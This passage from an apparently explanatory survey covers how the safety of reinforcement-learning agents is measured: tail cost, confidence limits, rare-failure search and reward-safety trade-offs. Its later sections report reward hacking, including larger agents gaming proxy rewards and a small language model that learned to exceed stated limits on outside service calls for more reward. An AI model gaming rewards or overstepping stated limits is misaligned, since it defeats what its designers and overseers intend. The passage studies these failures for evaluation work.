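In MountainCarContinuous, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. The requirement was to reach the top within 200 steps from every starting position, and none of the 12 original policies met it. VESPA produced a policy with a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 for ordinary starts. It also raised the mean return from 84 to 92, because the reward in this task favours reaching the top quickly.

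Such proofs require an exact model of the environment, and they take more computation as the policy gets larger and the state includes more variables. Evaluators of larger agents usually have to rely on test episodes.

### Tail cost

In CartPole the pole either falls or stays up, but in many other tasks one violating episode can be much worse than another. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. But its average cost over the worst 10% of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 100, four times the budget.

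Costs are never negative, so the mean cost is at least a tenth of the tail cost. An agent whose mean cost equals its budget of 25 can therefore have a tail cost as high as 250. The mean alone guarantees a tail cost of at most 25 only if the mean is 2.5 or less.

Tetteh and Fleming measured both quantities for five standard algorithms that try to keep the mean cost within a budget. They used three navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with a budget of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps, and tested each trained agent for 100 episodes. The table shows results for the only task on which they tested all five algorithms, averaged over three or four training runs.

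| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Across the three tasks, the tail cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO stayed within the budget on average, and about 73% of its total cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes. The other algorithms exceeded the budget even on average, so their mean cost was enough to show that they were unsafe. The three algorithms with the highest returns had the lowest tail costs, but these were still more than four times the budget.

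Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on this task. One let the agent see how much of its budget remained, and another adjusted the penalty according to the tail cost instead of the mean. As the constraints became stricter, the return fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to complete the task, so penalizing it for approaching them also discourages it from doing the task.

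### Where safe episodes also earn a high return

The results were different in four locomotion tasks, where simulated robots run or hop and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. For HalfCheetah, one of these robots, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean return of 3,146 and a tail cost of 581. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, which penalises the predicted tail cost, had a mean return of 2,868 and a tail cost of 0. OQ-SAC kept the tail cost within the budget in every training run on three of the four locomotion tasks, but on none of four navigation tasks.

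The good results in locomotion don't require OQ-SAC. On two of these tasks, training SAC-Lagrangian for a mean cost of 5 or 10 instead of 25 also brought the tail cost within the budget, although the researchers tried this with only one training seed.

They attribute the contrast between locomotion and navigation tasks to the episodes that the agents can produce. In a locomotion task, a robot can obey a speed limit and still run well. The OQ-SAC agent for HalfCheetah stayed within the budget in all 200 episodes of one evaluation, with a median return of 2,931. In the navigation task PointButton1, only 7% of evaluation episodes were safe and had a high return. This explanation is tentative because the tail was controllable only in locomotion tasks, which also differ from the navigation tasks in other ways.

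Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in the navigation task from the table above and trained one OQ-SAC agent for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

The return hardly changed across the runs with one, four and eight hazards, but the tail cost rose more than fourfold. The agent with two hazards stayed within the budget in more episodes than the agent with one, yet its tail cost was almost three times as high. Counting bad episodes can therefore rank agents differently from measuring how bad those episodes are. The table cannot establish how the number of hazards affects safety, because each row comes from a single training run and the agent in the two-hazard row had not learned the task.

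### Harm concentrated in a few episodes

Penalizing each violation in the reward does not solve this problem. An agent that kills one harmless animal in every second episode loses the same average return as one that kills five in every tenth episode, whatever the size of the penalty.

In their Craftax study, Singh and colleagues therefore trained an agent on a score calculated separately for each episode. The game reward counts almost in full as long as the episode contains at most one violation, and hardly at all after that. They compared this agent with one trained with an adjustable penalty, which limits average violations, and one with a fixed penalty. In the task that prohibits killing harmless animals, they chose agents with similar returns and tested each kind for about 2,400 episodes.

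| Training method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one violation | Mean violations in the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adjustable penalty | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The fixed-penalty agent had the worst tail, but its average violation rate was also about 1.8 times that of the agent with the per-episode score, so the average would have shown part of the difference. The adjustable-penalty agent is a better comparison because its average rate was nearly the same as that of the agent with the per-episode score. These two agents differed only slightly in their worst episodes, though by more than chance would explain.

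The gap was wider in a task where the agent may harvest up to eight units of wood per episode and each further unit is a violation. At similar returns, the agent with the per-episode score had more than one violation in 10% of its episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with the adjustable penalty. One training run in this task failed, which makes the result less certain.

Singh and colleagues concede that averages are the right measure for some requirements. If a limit on power or bandwidth applies over the long run, low use in one episode can offset high use in another. Their argument for looking at each episode applies to harms that later good conduct cannot undo, such as killing an animal.

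### How many clean episodes are enough

Tetteh and Fleming calculate each agent's tail cost by averaging its ten worst episodes out of 100. A rarer disaster may not occur in any of those 100 episodes. Running more test episodes makes rare violations more likely to appear.

The formula from the Mario study for missing an outcome in n attempts, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that n test episodes are all clean at a violation rate of p. The 95% upper limit on the violation rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

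(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works well for n above 30. After 100 clean episodes the limit is 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 test trips without touching anyone and then makes 200 trips a day in the hospital. That test result is compatible with a contact roughly every two days. To lower the limit to one contact in 10,000 trips, the robot would need 30,000 clean trips.

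If the test finds violations, the limit rises to about 4.7/n after one violation and 6.3/n after two. A robot with 12 contacts in 1,000 trips has a measured violation rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%.

Episodes without violations are even weaker evidence of low cost when a violation can be severe. In the locomotion tasks, a single episode can have a cost of up to 1,000. After 100 episodes with zero cost, up to 3% of episodes could still contain violations. If each of those had a cost of 1,000, the mean cost would be 30 and the tail cost 300, both above the budget of 25.

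The 3/n rule assumes that the test episodes are independent, that they come from the same conditions as actual use, and that a single agent was chosen before the test. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints for 1,000 episodes each, and every one has a true violation rate of 0.3%. On average, one of them will finish without a violation by luck. A developer who picks that checkpoint because of its clean record has to test it again on new episodes. The count also starts again after any further training.

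### Searching for rare failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that testing an agent can take more episodes than training it. One of their agents, controlling a simulated humanoid, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then failed about once in 110,000. By the 3/n rule, it would take 330,000 episodes without a failure to show that the failure rate is below that level. Even a test of 220,000 episodes would have a 14% chance of producing no failures. The mean return would not reveal these failures, because they would lower it by less than 0.001% even if each one reduced its episode's return to zero.

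Uesato and colleagues found failures faster by using earlier, weaker versions of the agent. These versions fail more often, so they provide enough examples to train a program that predicts which starting conditions are dangerous. The researchers then tested the final agent under the conditions with the highest predicted risk. In experiments with the humanoid and a simulated car, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as this search to find a failure in one task and 3,100 times as many in the other. The search depends on the final agent failing in the same kinds of situations as earlier versions, so it may miss a new kind of failure.

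In a comparison of 50 policies, 36 never failed under random testing, so random testing gave no way to choose among them. During training, return rose fairly steadily but resistance to failure did not, so the latest checkpoint was not necessarily the most reliable.

Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, can turn results from deliberately dangerous tests into a failure rate for normal use. It gives each test a weight equal to

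probability of the situation in normal use / probability of the situation in the test.

Suppose 1% of the delivery robot's trips go through a dense crowd, and the robot touches someone on one in 100 of those trips and never on any others. The overall rate is one contact in 10,000 trips. If the evaluator puts a crowd in half of the test trips, a contact occurs once in 200 trips, which is 50 times as often. To correct for the extra crowds, the evaluator counts each contact as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 contacts, so the estimate is 0.02/200, or one in 10,000 again. But the estimate will usually be too low if the test almost never includes some other dangerous situation.

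Recent work has extended the method to robots and language models. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) considers a policy for the robot Go2 that fails in about 0.036% of episodes. Random testing would take about 2,800 episodes to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100, so the researchers draw more of their tests from situations where they expect failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the method to certify a failure probability for a whole set of starting states.

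*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to language models on tests that they almost always pass. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%. Confirming that rate by random sampling would take about 300,000 error-free answers. The errors are concentrated among certain questions, so the method samples those questions more often. It also samples some ordinary questions, which limits the harm to the estimate if it has concentrated on the wrong ones.

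A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it picks its words partly at random. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often this randomness leads to a specified rare output. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces the output more often, then weight the results to recover the original model's rate. They tested the method on more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion. For one group of events with probabilities below one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the work of altering the model.

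Even so, the estimates are rough. For events this rare in the smaller of the two models, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Yang and colleagues used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates on larger ones would have taken too much computation. The events in the most efficient group were appearances of particular words or word fragments, which are much easier to define and check than a harmful series of actions by an agent.

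## Choosing between agents when safety costs reward

A developer who has measured both return and violations for several agents may find that the safest one earns the least, as happened with the Mario agents after 20,000 training episodes. Whether to use that agent depends on why it earns little. It may be too incompetent to reach any danger, it may give up reward to avoid danger, or its developers may have trained it under a stricter limit on violations than the safety requirement calls for.

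### Why a safe agent may earn little

For example, the delivery robot's best policy earns 80 per trip with no limit on contacts, 64 with a budget of two contacts per hundred trips, and 60 if it avoids all contact by always taking the empty service corridor. Suppose the hospital permits two contacts per hundred trips, but the developers trained the robot for none, and it earns 45. That is 35 less than the best policy earns with no limit. The hospital's requirement accounts for 16 of those points, the developers' stricter budget for 4, and poor driving for 15.

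In a realistic task nobody knows the best possible returns, so the evaluator has to find the cause by experiment.

To test whether an agent earns little reward because it is incompetent, an evaluator can measure its progress, such as the share of parcels delivered or the distance covered, and then run the same agent with the hazards removed. A robot that earns little even in an empty building has a problem unrelated to people. The evaluator should also check which route the robot takes, because a competent robot may still use the service corridor, as it learned to do in training, and earn 60 when it could earn 80.

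**Avoidance.** A safety comparison should include how often each agent comes close to a hazard and how many violations follow. Suppose two robots have each made 300 trips without a contact, but the first has passed 3,000 people and the second only 5. If the encounters are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on contacts per person passed is 0.1% for the first robot and 45% for the second. The second robot's record would be weak evidence of safety if the hospital closed the service corridor and the robot had to pass more people.

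A tight cost budget in training can lower an agent's return. Training another agent with a looser budget can test for this. If the return rises and violations stay within the requirement, the original budget was too tight. If the first agent's cost was already far below its budget, a looser one will probably change little.

An adjustable penalty can also make an agent too cautious by accident. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, explain that because the penalty lags behind the agent's behaviour, the agent behaves unsafely while the penalty is still small and becomes overcautious once it has grown large. One training run can therefore produce an unsafe checkpoint with a high return and, later, a safe one with a low return. Their method adds a temporary correction whenever the cost exceeds the budget. They also propose measuring how quickly an agent gets back within its budget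 and how much reward it keeps while doing so.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues included ordinary algorithms in their 2019 tests partly to show that an agent can do a task well without being safe. In their environments, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The robot is Point, which moves on a flat plane, Car, which has wheels, or Doggo, which has four legs. In 18 environments, each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25.

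The table shows results at the end of training, averaged over the 18 environments and three training runs in each. PPO and TRPO do not account for the cost, while the other three algorithms are designed to keep it within the budget. Both columns are relative to PPO, and an excess cost of 0 means the agent stayed within the budget.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above budget |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
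| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |

In nine of the ten pairs of algorithms, the one with the higher return also exceeds the budget by more. Kendall's tau between return and safety is therefore −0.8, whereas the relation was positive in the Mario and Atari studies. Here unsafe contacts do not reduce the reward, and the shortest way to a goal often leads through a hazard.

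The averages combine agents that trade reward for safety with agents that have learned almost nothing. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a relative return of 0.0 and an excess cost of 0.021. Unconstrained PPO learned to make Doggo walk, so the robot was controllable. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking. Their suite also has nine environments without hazards, which let a developer check whether an algorithm can learn the task.

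The constrained agents did better with the Point robot, which needs no walking skill. TRPO-Lagrangian reached 57% of PPO's return with an excess cost of 0.014. CPO still exceeded the budget, but it matched PPO's return with about a third of PPO's excess cost, so many of PPO's violations with this robot did not increase its return.

More hazards also made the same budget harder to meet. From the easier to the harder level, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 35% of PPO's to 13%, and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 51% to 15%. Their excess cost stayed below 4% of PPO's at both levels.

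Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it. Among agents that meet it, one ranks above another if it has a higher return or a lower average cost over all of training, and is no worse on the other measure. If one agent has the higher return and the other has the lower average cost, neither ranks above the other.

### Newer benchmarks

*CRAX* (June 2026) has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The researchers trained PPO and seven safe algorithms ten times on each and tested every final policy for 128 episodes. They chose ten runs because fewer gave unstable results. With three runs, as in Safety Gym, the margin of error on a final score averaged about 40% of the score.

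The table gives reward and then cost for some of the tasks. The budget is again 25, and PPO ignores it.

| Task and level | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 36.6 / 100.4 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 33.6 / 25.2 | 37.2 / 25.1 |
| Point Goal 2 | 30.0 / 97.3 | 16.7 / 7.3 | 64.1 / 23.4 | 73.3 / 24.6 |
| Point Push 1 | 64.5 / 227.7 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 64.3 / 24.4 |
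| Humanoid Velocity 1 | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 1,626 / 19.3 | 228 / 3.1 |
| Spider Lift 3 | 15.6 / 135.9 | 0.0 / 1.4 | 0.1 / 1.4 | 0.0 / 1.3 |

In Humanoid Velocity, a two-legged robot earns reward for running but has to obey a speed limit. PPO earns more than twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian by ignoring the limit, so at least part of the difference is reward that an agent must give up to be safe. FOCOPS breaks the limit least, but only because it barely learned to move. In the hardest version of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot should walk while keeping four feet off the ground. All three constrained algorithms stay far below the permitted level of violations but earn almost no reward.

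In Point Push, however, FOCOPS earns as much reward as PPO at about a ninth of the cost. In the second level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earns more than twice as much as PPO and stays within the budget. Solid obstacles first appear at that level, and hitting them may slow PPO down. But another algorithm, PPOSauté, earns a reward of 61.3 there with a cost of 126.9, so a high cost alone does not explain PPO's low reward.

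Some of the reward that agents seem to lose to safety constraints is lost to poor training settings. On the first level of Point Push, the researchers reduced the amount by which PPO-Lagrangian can change its policy in one update. Its reward rose from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just under 25. Unconstrained PPO earned only 64.5 with the original setting, though nobody tuned it in the same way. A developer who compared only the untuned agents would have blamed the safety constraint for PPO-Lagrangian's lower reward.

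The researchers trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening it to 35 gained. A developer who trains to a stricter limit than necessary as a precaution may therefore lose a lot of reward.

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget most often, in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but had the highest reward of any safe algorithm in only two. P3O stayed within the budget in 71% and had the highest safe reward in eight. These counts depend on very small differences. FOCOPS had the highest reward of all in the easiest Point Goal task but counted as unsafe because its cost was 25.1, just over the budget of 25. Algorithms that use up their whole budget settle close to 25, so whether they count as safe is partly chance. P3O's eight also include Spider Lift, where its reward was 0.1.

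Final results also conceal what happened during training. The researchers calculated how far each agent's cost C exceeded the budget d, averaged over the whole of training:

average of max(C − d, 0)/d.

A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the budget by 50% on average. Ranking the algorithms by how early in training they reached a high reward gave a different order from ranking them by final reward. P3O learned fastest on average among four safe algorithms, but it had the most excess cost during training on every easy-level task except one. In Humanoid Velocity, its average excess was larger than the entire budget. It still finished within the budget, but with less reward than PPO-Lagrangian. Excess cost during training matters if the robot trains in the real world.

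OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a software library, describes the same trade-off. It compares four algorithms on four tasks, with five training runs each. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned the most reward, but their violations fluctuated more. P3O and PCPO, a variant of CPO, earned less but were safer. The published plots leave out episodes more than three standard deviations from the mean, which may include the episodes that matter for tail cost.

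OmniSafe describes P3O as conservative compared with PPO-Lagrangian, but in *CRAX* P3O exceeded the budget by more than PPO-Lagrangian did during training on most tasks. The two papers' experiments used different tasks, settings and lengths of training. An algorithm's reputation for caution therefore can't replace measuring the agent trained with it.

### Raising the penalty step by step

A developer can look for a good compromise between reward and safety by training a series of agents with increasing penalties. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes doing this in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent has to create patterns, remove them or find an exit, and its side effects are the damage it does to other patterns on the way.

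In the creation task, agents achieved either moderately high reward or few side effects, but not both. The overall score was

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1,000) − 200 × side effects,

where length is the number of steps the agent took. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores zero, and every trained agent scored less than that. The designers' choice of 200 as the weight for side effects helps decide this result, but it also shows why an evaluator should include an inactive agent in the comparison.

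In the removal task, changing the penalty made little difference as long as it was small. Above a coefficient of about 0.35, the agents' performance dropped quickly, but side effects fell to near zero only at higher coefficients. Between those points, agents were less useful and still unsafe. The penalty had made the safest agents stop attempting the task, so their low return was a form of incompetence.

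None of the penalties produced a safe agent in the navigation task. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but it remained substantial. The levels contain fragile green patterns and robust yellow ones, which soon recover from any disturbance. The agents never reliably learned to walk through the yellow patterns instead of the green. An agent that could tell the patterns apart might face a quite different trade-off between reward and safety.

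The same conflict appears in text games. Pan and colleagues (2023) built MACHIAVELLI from 134 interactive stories in which the player chooses what a character does next. They labelled the scenes for harm, unethical acts and the pursuit of power, separately from the game's reward. An agent trained to maximise reward behaved worse on these measures than one that chose at random. Simple methods of steering agents towards ethical choices improved their behaviour, though this conflicted somewhat with maximising reward.

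### Where safety and reward improve together

Safety measures can also raise the return. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), a simulated drone learned to fly a figure eight in five seconds. It earned up to 1 point at each of 250 steps, depending on its distance from the ideal position. A safety filter, a kind of shield, used a model of the drone to predict its motion 20 steps ahead and replaced any unsafe action with the closest safe one.

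The researchers trained some agents with the filter and others without it. When training with the filter, they also deducted reward for each correction and started every episode from a safe state. In the final test, all the agents used the filter and none violated a limit. Those trained with it had an average return of 214.1 at the best setting, compared with 210.3 for the best of the agents trained with a penalty for violations and 200.2 for ordinary training. They violated the limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 67.0% for that penalty and 82.8% for ordinary training.

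Safety still reduced reward in this task. The researchers set the position limits 5% inside the figure eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. One ordinary agent, tested without the filter, averaged 229.0, about 15 points more than the best safe result. Training with the filter recovered part of the reward lost to the filter. Its 3.8-point lead over the best penalty is small compared with the variation in returns, which was about 14 points.

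As with the shielded Snake agents, removing the filter could greatly reduce performance. The agent with a return of 214.1 got only 31.2 without it. An agent trained with a larger deduction for corrections averaged 210.7 both with and without the filter, but every type of agent violated the limits when the filter was removed.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then tested the method on a real drone, where the maximum return was 375. Agents trained with the filter reached 316.1 and had violated the limits in 6.3% of their simulated training steps. Agents trained with a penalty reached 311.7 and had violated the limits in 14.3% of steps, while those with ordinary training reached 263.5 and had violated them in 47.7%.

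In self-play driving, copies of one policy control the vehicles in a simulation and learn from each other's behaviour. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without human driving data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). The policy achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in simulation.

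A driving reward can favor safe driving by penalizing collisions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares two rewards. The simple one has terms for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, and the complex one adds terms for comfort and staying in lane. A collision lowers the reward directly, and it may also prevent the car from reaching its goal. Gigaflow, the system behind the 17.5-year result, varied the weights of its reward terms during training, so the policy encountered cars with different driving styles.

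*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives collision rates for agents trained on different numbers of road maps. The table shows results without human data, in traffic that follows a standard rule-based driving model.

| Training maps | Benchmark score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.296 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 0.577 | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.842 | 5.8% |
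| 10,000 | 0.876 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.893 | 3.8% |

Score and safety improve together until the last step, where the score rises slightly and so does the rate of at-fault collisions. The rise in collisions may be due to chance, since each rate has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The score is a test result, not the training reward, and if it deducts points for collisions, that partly explains why it improves with safety. Even the best of these agents caused a collision in more than 3% of its tests, which is too often to justify putting it on a road.

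Reward and safety do not always agree in self-play. With the simple reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, agents almost never collided with copies of themselves, but their collision rate was about ten times as high in the rule-based traffic, and further training did not steadily reduce it. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed the Gigaflow approach on a map of a real city. Their agents performed worse than Gigaflow's, partly because they exploited a weakness in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. A policy learns to obey a rule in self-play only if the reward penalizes breaking it or breaking it leads to collisions with other cars.

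A higher benchmark score can also reflect riskier driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares DrivoR, a model that drives from camera images, with a self-play version. DrivoR did better on the hardest set of tests, which the researchers attribute to a less safe driving style. Its average collision speed over all tests was 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the self-play version. A collision at the higher speed has about seven times the energy.

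### A rule for choosing

When agents differ in both return and safety, a developer can first exclude those whose 95% upper limit on the violation rate is above the permitted rate, and then pick the highest return among the rest. Suppose the permitted rate is 2%, and three agents have each completed 300 test episodes:

| Agent | Return | Episodes with a violation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 12 | 6.4% |
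| B | 90 | 1 | 1.6% |
| C | 60 | 0 | 1.0% |

The rule excludes A and chooses B. A has the highest reward, but its violation rate may be more than three times the permitted rate. Choosing on safety alone would mean selecting C and giving up 30 points for a difference of one violation, which could easily be due to chance.

The choice of agent depends on the permitted rate, so the developer should set that rate before seeing any results. Under the rule, the developer would choose A at a permitted rate of 7%, choose C at 1.5%, and reject all three at 0.5%. An agent may be rejected only because 300 episodes are too few to show that it meets the limit, so a rejection doesn't prove that the agent is unsafe.

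An agent that is only moderately safer than required will often fail the test if there are too few episodes. With 300 episodes and a 2% limit, an agent passes if it has at most one violation, and an agent with a true violation rate of 1% would pass only about 20% of the time. With 1,000 episodes, the same agent could have up to 12 violations and would pass about 79% of the time. So a developer who can't run more test episodes has a good reason to train the agent to a stricter limit than the requirement, even if that lowers its reward.

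Testing many agents raises the risk that one passes by luck. Among 20 agents with a true rate of exactly 2%, the chance that at least one passes with 300 episodes is almost 30%, so the chosen agent needs a second test.

The rule also needs a minimum return, or it may select an agent like the motionless ones in Spider Lift. If some violations are much worse than others, the rule needs a limit on tail cost as well.

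Before discarding C, the developer should find out why it earns only 60. If it makes little progress even without hazards, it has no advantage over B. If it drives well but was trained with a very tight budget, another training run with a looser budget might produce an agent that earns more than B and still passes the test.

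## Violations that increase as training raises reward

Developers often resume training an agent that has passed a safety test because they want a higher return. Further training produces a new policy, and the old test result does not apply to it. If violations earn reward, the new policy may have a higher return and a higher violation rate.

### More capable agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of this problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards, called proxy rewards, for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a proxy reward and also calculated a "true" reward, which represented what a designer would want.

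In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars only slightly. Agents with larger networks permanently stopped their cars on the slip road, so the cars on the motorway, which outnumbered them, never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

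The researchers varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of these cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. The change was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

An agent can be safer even when its true reward is lower. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was based on the cost of treatment. The larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which lowered the true reward by making treatment more expensive.

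Besides comparing networks of different sizes, Pan and colleagues trained one Riverraid agent for longer, on a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but the true reward fell as training continued. Larger networks had caused no harm with what appears to be the same proxy, so a proxy that is safe with a larger network may still fail with more training.

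### Why the correlation disappears

A developer cannot rule out a drop in the true reward by checking that it correlates with the proxy reward. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 episodes at two checkpoints, one from the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy reward. It was lower at the later checkpoint but still clearly positive in most tasks, including some where the true reward had dropped. The correlation does not change if a bad behavior lowers the true reward by the same amount in every episode.

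Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain how a proxy can look good before training and fail afterwards. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions produced by a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. They define reward hacking as occurring when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic task, the base policy imitates human drivers, who rarely stop indefinitely on a slip road. In human driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Training then moves the agent to behaviour that was too rare under the base policy to affect this correlation.

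A small invented example shows the process. The delivery robot makes three kinds of trip:

- A cautious trip earns a reward of 40 and is worth 40 to the hospital.
- A brisk trip earns 60 and is worth 60.
- A trip through a closed isolation ward earns 80 and is worth 0.

At the start, 1% of trips go through the ward, and the rest are half cautious and half brisk. The correlation between reward and value is 0.73.

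Developers of language models often add a penalty to training, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best policy under this penalty gives each course of behaviour its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β therefore shifts more probability towards high rewards. The table applies this formula to the robot. The first column gives the factor by which the probability of one kind of trip grows relative to that of another that earns 20 points less.

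| Factor per 20 points | Trips through the ward | Mean reward | Mean value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1% | 50.3 | 49.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 4% | 56.1 | 52.6 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 16% | 61.6 | 49.2 | −0.67 |
| 50 | 50% | 69.8 | 29.9 | −0.97 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 79.1 | 2.8 | −1.00 |

The mean value rises and then collapses, as the true reward did in Riverraid, but trips through the ward increase from the beginning. In the second row they have quadrupled while the robot is still becoming more useful, so counting violations gives an earlier warning than measuring overall value.

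Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how far the original correlation r can be trusted. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. In the second row, the formula guarantees that the robot's value rises by at least 2.4 points, and it actually rises by 3.1. In the third row, the guaranteed minimum change and the actual change are both slightly below zero. At larger values of χ², the correlation of 0.73 no longer guarantees any improvement.

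They tested this in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, in a chat model trained on a learned reward, and in Leike and colleagues' tomato-watering grid. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone left the true reward well below the base policy's. The true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 for the chat model and from 5.9 to 2.4 for the tomato agent. A penalty for moving away from the base policy kept the true reward above its starting level in every task. However, for each kind of penalty, they reported the weight that gave the highest true reward, and a developer with only the proxy could not measure the true reward.

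### A small language model and stated rules

In these tasks the proxy left out something the designers wanted the agent to achieve. Shen trained agents built on Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks where the reward could be an accurate measure of useful work and the instructions stated the rules. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

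In one family of tasks, the agent completes computing jobs with its own resources and with calls to an outside service. The instructions state how many calls it may make. Each task has a reward conflict because nothing prevents extra calls, but the agent can always reach the minimum goal within the allowance. A program counts the calls and records a violation if the total exceeds the allowance. Each task has a second version with the same jobs, tools and reward but a larger allowance.

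Shen tested the starting model, a version trained on the task reward, and a version that also received a penalty for violations. Each model made two attempts at 24 tasks under each allowance. A work score of 1 means the agent did all the available work.

| | Starting model | Trained on task reward | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, small allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Attempts with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
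| Attempts with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work, large allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward raised real output by about a third and nearly tripled the violation rate, but a reviewer who looked only at the completed jobs would have seen steady progress. The third row counts only violations that earned more than any compliant attempt could have. The model also became more skilled, because it did more work even where the extra calls were allowed (last row).

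Training on the task reward led to violations even on tasks where the model previously had none. On nine such tasks, the starting model stayed within the limit in all four attempts at each. After training, it broke the limit in 32 of 36 attempts.

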